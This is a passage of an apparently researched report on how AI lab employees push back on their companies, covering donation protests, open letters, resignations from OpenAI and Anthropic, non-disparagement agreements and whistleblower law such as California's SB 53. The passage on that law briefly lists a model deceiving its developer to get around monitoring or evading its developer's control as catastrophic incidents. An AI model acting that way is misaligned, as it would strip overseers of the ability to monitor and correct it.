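Employees had more success when they objected to political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network that favours lighter rules on AI. In May 2026 OpenAI staff raised this at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the network. Transformer questioned how complete the separation was, because one of the network's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

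By July, seven employees had also given more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival group that supports tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That was less than 1% of the Brockmans' gift, but it made the disagreement public. Around the start of October, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to make a second $25 million donation. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits the employees.

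These are probably the concessions 80,000 Hours meant when it wrote that OpenAI staff had won "meaningful clarifications and commitments". The staff made a specific demand about a person they could reach, and they kept at it for months. Meeting the demand also didn't hurt the business. OpenAI didn't have to delay a model or lose a customer, and Brockman didn't say he had changed his mind about regulation.

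### Whether safety researchers should say what they fear

Many safety researchers at the labs think AI could kill or disempower humanity, but few campaign on it while employed, partly because they want to keep their influence. Managers listen to people they trust, and someone who has told a newspaper that the company is endangering the world may stop hearing about launches early enough to improve them. Neel Nanda's advice to call out scaremongering as readily as real danger reflects this concern. A forecast that turns out wrong also makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

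The argument for speaking is that outsiders have to base their decisions on what insiders tell them. Sacks wrote to the lab leaders, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* told the public too little. In a critique quoted by Mowshowitz, Soares points to the phrase "emerging risks", which a reader may take to mean models that sometimes break out of a test, though some signers mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, because a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signers.

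Keeping quiet to preserve influence also has a poor record in the Pentagon dispute. Alex Turner spent months trying to stop Google's deal from inside, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had lunch with Dean, messaged the chief executive and wrote a framework of limits for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed at his request. Google never evaluated it. Senior managers had insisted that the company wouldn't give in. Turner anticipates the reply that the powerful colleagues he criticises were saving their political capital. They may have been, and a safety researcher could reasonably care more about a future model than a military contract. But someone who stays quiet for that reason should be able to name the decision they are saving their political capital for.

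Signing *Pacing the Frontier* evidently didn't ruin anyone's standing. Saachi Jain signed in July and in September was explaining OpenAI's decision to shelve a model. Nanda and Rohin Shah, who both rely on trust inside Google DeepMind, also signed. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because two of the employers had endorsed the letter and it criticised none of them.

As a compromise, the letter's website let signers add comments in a personal capacity, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. Some went far beyond the shared text. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Axios and The Next Web both quoted Gao, so press coverage of the carefully mild letter also included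 one signer's stronger fears.

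## Resigning, quietly or in public

Staff who lose an argument inside a lab can still resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organisation through exit, which means leaving, or voice, which means complaining in the hope of changing it. Either can push managers to improve. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality and would complain loudest are often the first to leave. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the shippers most annoyed by the state railway switched to trucks. The railway's managers had public funding, so the lost revenue didn't worry them much, and their most demanding customers had stopped complaining.

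A safety researcher's resignation may embarrass the lab and cost it some money, but it may also remove someone who would have objected to the next rushed launch.

### What each way of leaving costs

| Way of leaving | Equity | Access | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently | Unvested shares | Inside information, though old colleagues may still talk | Little risk, but outsiders learn nothing |
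| With a public explanation | Unvested shares, and any others that a contract puts at risk | Old colleagues may be afraid to talk | Critics examine the leaver's motives, and other labs may hesitate to hire |
| With others | The same for each person | The group keeps its shared knowledge | Harder to dismiss as one person's grievance |
| To another organisation | Often replaced by new shares | Depends on the new employer | Critics can put the move down to ambition |

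Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees must stay for a set time to keep them. For example, a $4 million grant (an invented figure) might vest evenly over four years, with nothing vesting before six months. A researcher who left after four months would forfeit all of it, while one who left after six would keep $500,000 in shares. Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so former staff still depend on its goodwill. Anthropic's listing should end that dependence for its staff once they are allowed to sell, so resigning would put less of their money at risk.

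### Leaving to found Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman.

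At first the new company was more cautious. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but chose not to release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. A year later it published the first safety framework, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon imitated. The founders may have influenced OpenAI's safety policy more as competitors than they could have as staff.

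They also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot had spread inside OpenAI the previous autumn, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch their own within weeks, which became ChatGPT. If the account is right, holding back Claude did not prevent the race Anthropic feared, because having Anthropic as a rival was enough to speed up OpenAI.

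Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and some people who share its founders' original worry have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Whether the founders were right to leave depends on how much safer AI becomes when a careful lab leads.

Other people left OpenAI for organisations that don't compete with it. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*. Beth Barnes founded METR, which now tests the labs' models, though like any evaluator it needs their permission to see unreleased ones. Paul Christiano left in 2021 to start a research nonprofit, and five years later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee that can halt a release. He has more formal power over OpenAI's models as a director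 than he had as an employee.

### Safety staff leave OpenAI in 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned on the same day in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Three days later, Leike explained his resignation, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

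In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that spring, told Fortune that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence there had fallen from about 30 to about 16 as more people left. He didn't think they had coordinated, and described people individually giving up.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Eleven days after Leike's post, it announced both a new Safety and Security Committee and the start of training for its next frontier model. The departures may have sped up the committee's creation, but there is no sign that they slowed the training. The departures also strengthened OpenAI's competition, since Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded another lab, Safe Superintelligence.

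### The departures of February 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter drew roughly a million views, according to Lichtenberg. It described several interlocking crises rather than a decision that Anthropic could reverse. Sharma's plans after leaving included writing poetry. Axios reported that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, and that the White House and Congress were paying hardly any attention to such warnings.

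Later that month Anthropic narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, the opposite of what someone who resigned out of worry would want. It also refused the Pentagon's terms, which hurt the company considerably. Nothing on record connects either decision to Sharma's resignation.

### Jacob Coxon's seven posts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026,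 *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Several colleagues backed him publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

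The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's post, and credits these replies for most of the difference. Another explanation, from Lichtenberg, is that Coxon's audience already distrusted the industry. Public opinion had turned against data centres that year, and 64% of people in one poll opposed building them rapidly. Lichtenberg also warns that people often believe a claim because they keep seeing it. The number of views therefore doesn't show that Coxon was more right than Leike or Sharma. The replies are better evidence, because they came from people who knew the work and had something to lose by agreeing.

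Coxon had planned the announcement, and The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post. Critics pointed to this planning and to his short time at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving up the shares helped his credibility because he could say he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so later. His most serious charge was therefore a prediction, which Anthropic could neither disprove nor correct.

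### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic first responded by telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 12 September Amodei published his three-step plan for pacing AI, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He told CBS News in an interview (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), "We need to slow down."

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

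That is too harsh, because Amodei did commit Anthropic to outside evaluators that week and delayed a training run in November. It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. Four days is a short time to write a long policy essay, and the heads of several other companies responded in the same news cycle, which suggests that Amodei had started before Coxon resigned. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for slowdowns two days before the resignation. Amodei also said that no particular incident had prompted the November delay. Coxon may have influenced when and how strongly Amodei spoke more than what he decided.

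Politicians responded faster than they had to earlier resignations. Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but he was already drafting it.

Coxon was disappointed. In November he told an audience at Stanford that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind" (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He now thinks that organising nationally works better than protesting against a company, and he wants governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI. Ten days after the talk, he joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing.

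At Stanford he also said that the labs talk about slowing down only to prevent a "mass exodus" of staff. He meant this as an accusation, but if it's true, executives fear resignations. Andrew Freedman suggested that the same fear may have contributed to OpenAI's August pause. On this view, a single resignation matters mainly as a sign that more could follow.

### The agreement Daniel Kokotajlo wouldn't sign

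The clearest change to come from any of these departures was in the terms of leaving. When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, which would have bound him for life. He refused, although he stood to lose equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's wealth.

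The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff who said nothing were content or afraid of losing their shares. But this kind of secrecy lasts only as long as everyone signs. If 50 people leave and each has a 97% chance of signing (invented figures), there is a 78% chance that at least one will refuse and be free to talk.

On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision, that he should have, and that it was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. On 22 May Vox published more documents. Altman's signature was on some of the papers that gave the company power over former employees' equity. Other documents showed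 that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, and that it could exclude former staff from the share sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

OpenAI reversed the practice a day later, within a week of the first article. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from any promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. The company apologised, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

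Anthropic, a competitor, followed with a similar change in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements. He wrote that it was removing them from its standard contracts and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

It also lasted long enough to help Coxon, who in 2026 could accuse OpenAI of gambling with people's lives while still owning its equity. Under the terms that Kokotajlo refused, Coxon might have had to choose between criticizing the company and keeping his equity.

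### Why Kokotajlo succeeded

Kokotajlo objected to one clause, so OpenAI knew what it would have to change. Reporters had the documents, so the company could not deny it. The clause was embarrassing for a company that claimed to work for the benefit of humanity, and it threatened every current employee, since all of them would leave one day. Reversing it also cost OpenAI no revenue, because the company gave up only a power to cancel equity that, by its own account, it had never used.

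A second complaint from the same month suggests that the first succeeded mainly because OpenAI had to give up little to resolve it. The second was about OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. That promise was also specific, and breaking it was at least as embarrassing, but keeping it would have meant taking chips away from products and research. OpenAI closed the team instead. The evidence for the second complaint was also weaker, since it came from anonymous sources rather than signed papers, and this may partly explain the different outcome.

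Decisions about training are harder to change in all these ways. The danger is usually a prediction, and the records that might support it are confidential. A former employee's warning that AI could cause an extinction does little to embarrass a lab that already tells investors the same thing. A delay costs far more than rewriting exit papers, and a rival may take advantage of it. Finally, stopping a training run requires many people to refuse to work on it, whereas one person can expose a secret contract by refusing to sign it.

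A researcher who resigns over training can still use part of Kokotajlo's approach by naming something the company could fix quickly. For example, if the complaint is that the company cut the testing period from four weeks to one and should restore it, managers can check the claim and reverse the cut without serious disruption. A general complaint like "Anthropic is racing" gives them nothing to correct. However, restoring the testing period is a far smaller demand than a pause, so a researcher who thinks only a pause would help may reasonably argue for one instead and accept that the argument will probably fail.

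### The people left behind

Kokotajlo's figures for OpenAI show how Hirschman's problem can affect a safety team. Suppose 15 of the original 30 people would have fought a rushed launch, and 12 of them were among the 14 who left (the split is invented). The team loses just under half its members, but the share willing to object falls from 50% to 19% (three of 16). Managers would find the remaining team easier to work with and might not realise why.

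After a very public resignation, managers may also lose trust in the safety researchers who stay. Executives could decide that safety researchers are likely to talk to the press, so they might tell those researchers less about upcoming models, which could do as much harm as losing the person who resigned.

On the other hand, a resignation can make it easier for colleagues to speak. Hubinger and Marks are more senior than Coxon and had more to lose, but they only had to confirm what he had already written. Once their chief executive also agreed with him, Anthropic could hardly punish them for it. A resignation also makes later threats to leave more believable, if some of the remaining staff are willing to make them.

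People who resign can limit the damage their leaving does. Alex Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal first, and left Google DeepMind only after Google had ignored him. People who are leaving can also finish or hand over any safeguards that depend on them, and tell a director privately what they are about to say in public. If several people intend to go, they could leave together with a shared demand, instead of one at a time as OpenAI's staff did in 2024.

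What a lab loses when someone resigns depends most on that person's job. Critics faulted Coxon for having worked on pretraining and not alignment, and this does make him less of an authority on whether Anthropic's safety methods work. But his resignation took nobody away from the safety teams, and Anthropic lost someone who was making its models more capable. By contrast, when Leike left OpenAI, the company lost the person in charge of working out how to control its models.

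## Reporting danger to managers, regulators or the public

People who resign can describe their fears in general terms without revealing anything confidential. Warning others about something specific, such as a dangerous test result that managers have hidden, is harder because staff have usually signed an agreement to keep such evidence secret. An employee who reports it anyway is a whistleblower, and whether the company may punish them depends on the law.

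### When a danger breaks no law

Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but mostly for people who report illegal acts. California's general whistleblower law, for example, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe the employer has broken a law. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may be legal, so that law may not protect an employee who reports it.

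The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only when they come from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. New York's protections are broader than most states'. Its law covers reports of dangers that aren't illegal, and it extends to contractors, so a researcher may gain protection by moving from a lab's San Francisco office to its New York one.

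In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. According to the National Law Review, they wanted companies to stop using contracts to silence staff, set up an anonymous way to report safety concerns, support open criticism, and promise not to retaliate against people who went outside the company after its internal process had failed.

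### Telling the company

OpenAI published its internal reporting policy four months after the letter and expanded it in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees and contractors report "AI Safety Concerns", including failures to follow the company's safety framework, anonymously if they wish. The compliance team consults experts and may pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

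This review is meant to find out whether "the right decision makers" had enough information when they made a decision. The policy states that it is not a formal investigation. The review would help an employee whose test result never reached the chief executive, but would do little for one who thinks a fully informed chief executive made a reckless choice.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports lab staff and campaigns for stronger protection, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the expanded policy at least partly met eight of them and was the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published. But the policy offers no appeal, and it doesn't establish that staff could enforce its promises against retaliation in court in cases where the law doesn't already protect them.

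Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to the president if they concern Kaplan. Kaplan and the president, Daniela Amodei, are both founders, so an employee who thinks the founders are rushing a model would have to report this to one of them. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy, which AIWI called a first for a frontier lab.

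As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no such policy. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI won't name the company.

Reporting internally can be risky. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays rewards to whistleblowers. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, but people who had done so made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. The two groups aren't fully comparable, since one consists of people who won rewards and the other of people whose employers punished them. If they were, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who didn't. Still, a company can't easily retaliate against someone it hasn't identified,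 and its own lawyers work for the company, so AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer first is sensible.

An employee can also go to the board, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023. At OpenAI the compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the board's safety committee, and the policy describes no direct route for staff. California now requires the largest developers to show their directors all reports from the anonymous channel at least once a quarter. A report could still wait almost three months, and the model it concerns might be on sale by then.

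### What SB 53 protects

SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowers. It gives the most protection to a "covered employee", whom the definitions published by FindLaw describe as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the term could cover everyone with any responsibility for information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

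A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

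- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list excludes lawful activities of the federal government and any cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step, however much damage the attack does.

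The employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, not proof. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate against the employee or use a contract to prevent the report. It must also tell covered employees about these rights.

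SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. A covered employee may use the channel in good faith, but the law forbids retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

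An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is decided, such as keeping the employee in the job, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

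The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit. How much an employee could win is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI expects successful plaintiffs to receive damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages and for setting no proper time limit for suing.

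### One hidden test result

Suppose a large lab in San Francisco tests a new model, and in 9 of 40 trials it gives usable expert help in making a deadly pathogen. The manager in charge deletes the result, and the lab publishes a report claiming the model showed no dangerous ability in biology. Three people know the truth: the safety evaluator who ran the trials, an engineer on the payments team who saw the result in a shared folder, and a contractor who helped with the tests. Each considers telling the attorney general.

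| | The lab hid the result | The lab published the result and launched anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety evaluator** | Protected | Protected |
| **Payments engineer** | Protected | Probably not protected |
| **Contractor** | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so hiding the result is a violation. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation, including the engineer. If the lab had published the result and launched the model without breaking its own framework, there would be no violation to report, and only the evaluator, as a covered employee, could safely report the danger itself.

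The contractor knows as much as the evaluator but has neither protection. A contractor who has worked full-time for the lab for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Staff of independent evaluators such as METR have a weaker argument, since they work for another organisation. Ganz and Koch note in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the lab can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from warning the lab's own board.

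Securities law might help if the lab's shares trade publicly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also protects employees of those companies' contractors. Anthropic is now listed, so a contractor there may be safer reporting that the false result misled investors than reporting that the model could cause an epidemic.

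Even for the evaluator, the law offers protection but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the warning. The Institute for Law & AI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the companies, has no clear power to make a company change what it is doing.

### The executive OpenAI dismissed

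In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety in the preceding weeks. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies this.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions from that. Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is true, because they can't check it.

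SB 53 had just taken effect, but its rules on dangers probably wouldn't have helped her. Harm to children from a sexual chatbot isn't one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk the law covers, however many children it affects. She would have needed to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some law. If she had shown that, and OpenAI had punished her within 90 days of the report, another California law, SB 497, would have required OpenAI to rebut a presumption of retaliation.

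### Going to Washington

People who report to the SEC already have some federal protection. In July 2024 OpenAI insiders complained that the company's agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. According to The Information, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such disclosures (Transformer, *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

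The complaint had a strong legal basis, because SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede people from contacting the agency, and a contract can violate the rule even if it deterred nobody. No penalty against OpenAI is publicly known, but the company published its first reporting policy that October. The current version says staff are "always free" to report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

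The SEC deals with investors' losses, though, and no federal law specifically protects people who report dangerous AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. SB 53 mentions only a "federal authority", which may not include Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

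As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since its referral to committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues described both the bill and the amendment as proposals, and neither is known to have become law since.

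In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want several changes. The bill protects reports of danger only if the company "failed to appropriately respond". An employer could point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a memo, and argue that the employee has no protection. The bill also leaves out staff of outside evaluators and people who report violations of state AI laws, and it does nothing for foreign workers who would lose their visas along with their jobs.

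The bill also doesn't specify whether back pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If equity counts, an engineer who was wrongly dismissed and won the case a year later would receive about $1.1 million in double back pay. If only salary counts, the engineer would receive about $557,000, which is no more than the pay they lost, so the doubling would add no deterrent for the company.

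### The European route

European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone make a report. Like most American laws, it covers only reports about breaches of the law. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can be a breach.

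In November 2025 the EU AI Office, which oversees those developers, opened a secure channel for reports. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if their own governments lack experts who can understand a warning. But SB 53 doesn't list foreign agencies among those a covered employee may tell. An evaluator in San Francisco who reports only to the EU office may reach better-informed officials but have no protection at home.

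Google DeepMind's staff in London can also use Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law.

### Going to the press

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects an employee who tells a journalist, even if the danger is imminent. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct. EU law may protect someone who goes public if the authorities or the company failed to act on an earlier report in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt similar conditions, with an exception for classified information.

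Yet the press has produced the fastest known result. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first article about it. The documents were exit contracts, which were safe for the public to read, but a newspaper couldn't safely print the hidden pathogen result in full.

Employees who go public lack protection, which matters most when official channels are too slow. A monthly update and a quarterly report to directors don't help if the launch is on Friday. But an employee who is wrong about an imminent danger could cause a panic or reveal a weakness before the company has fixed it, so there is a case for requiring people to try a regulator first whenever they have time.

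### Whether California's protection is real

The San Francisco Public Press concluded in a December 2025 investigation that SB 53 gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Earlier drafts of the bill covered contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed most of these people and narrowed the dangers the rest could report. By comparison, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors and reports of any safety hazard. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause.

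The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it protects people who report unsafe practices that may not violate any law, which he called a "very bold new step". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said it was meant to protect the public without letting large numbers of people use the law unfairly against companies or expose trade secrets.

The critics are right about who lost protection, but they overstate how much a covered employee has to prove. The law covers reports of a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material" risk, and reasonable cause is enough, whereas the Public Press says the law generally protects reports only after harm has occurred. The newspaper seems to have confused the incidents that define who is covered with the dangers that a covered employee may report. Wiener also overstates how new the law is, given the older laws for other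 industries, though SB 53 did add something that California's general whistleblower law lacks.

The threshold is harder to defend. An evaluator with good evidence that a model could kill 40 people is not protected when reporting it unless the company has also broken a law. New York's law covers reports of a serious danger to even one person. Nobody has explained why an AI company should be freer than a railway to punish someone for such a warning.

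### Secrets worth keeping

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A complete record of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone else make it, and a rival or foreign government could exploit details of a lab's security. In the post announcing its policy, OpenAI (2026) cites national security as its reason for forbidding staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

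Secrecy is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against a confidential report to the attorney general, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the law leaves out contractors. The contractor in the invented case already knows the secret and would tell the same official as the evaluator. However, the Institute for Law & AI found no requirement that the attorney general's channel guarantee confidentiality or anonymity, so both companies and whistleblowers have some reason to worry.

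Since 2016, federal law has protected people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The protection does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

A whistleblower can avoid much of the problem by leaving out the dangerous details. The evaluator could report that the model gave usable help in 9 of 40 trials and that the manager deleted the figure, and say where investigators can find the original record, without including any of the model's answers. Insiders can also use AIWI's Third Opinion service to put questions to independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

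### Reports under the new laws

By early December 2026, no employee was publicly known to have made a report under SB 53. The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI in February came from outside the company. Employees may have made confidential reports without the public learning of them, because the law keeps such reports out of public records and a company that settles a complaint has little reason to announce it.

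Staff may also doubt that reporting is worthwhile. In a survey of frontier lab employees by AIWI, a whistleblower group, every respondent was "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch cite the survey without giving the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions may be unusually distrustful. California's attorney general has since announced plans to hire an AI expert. The office must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.
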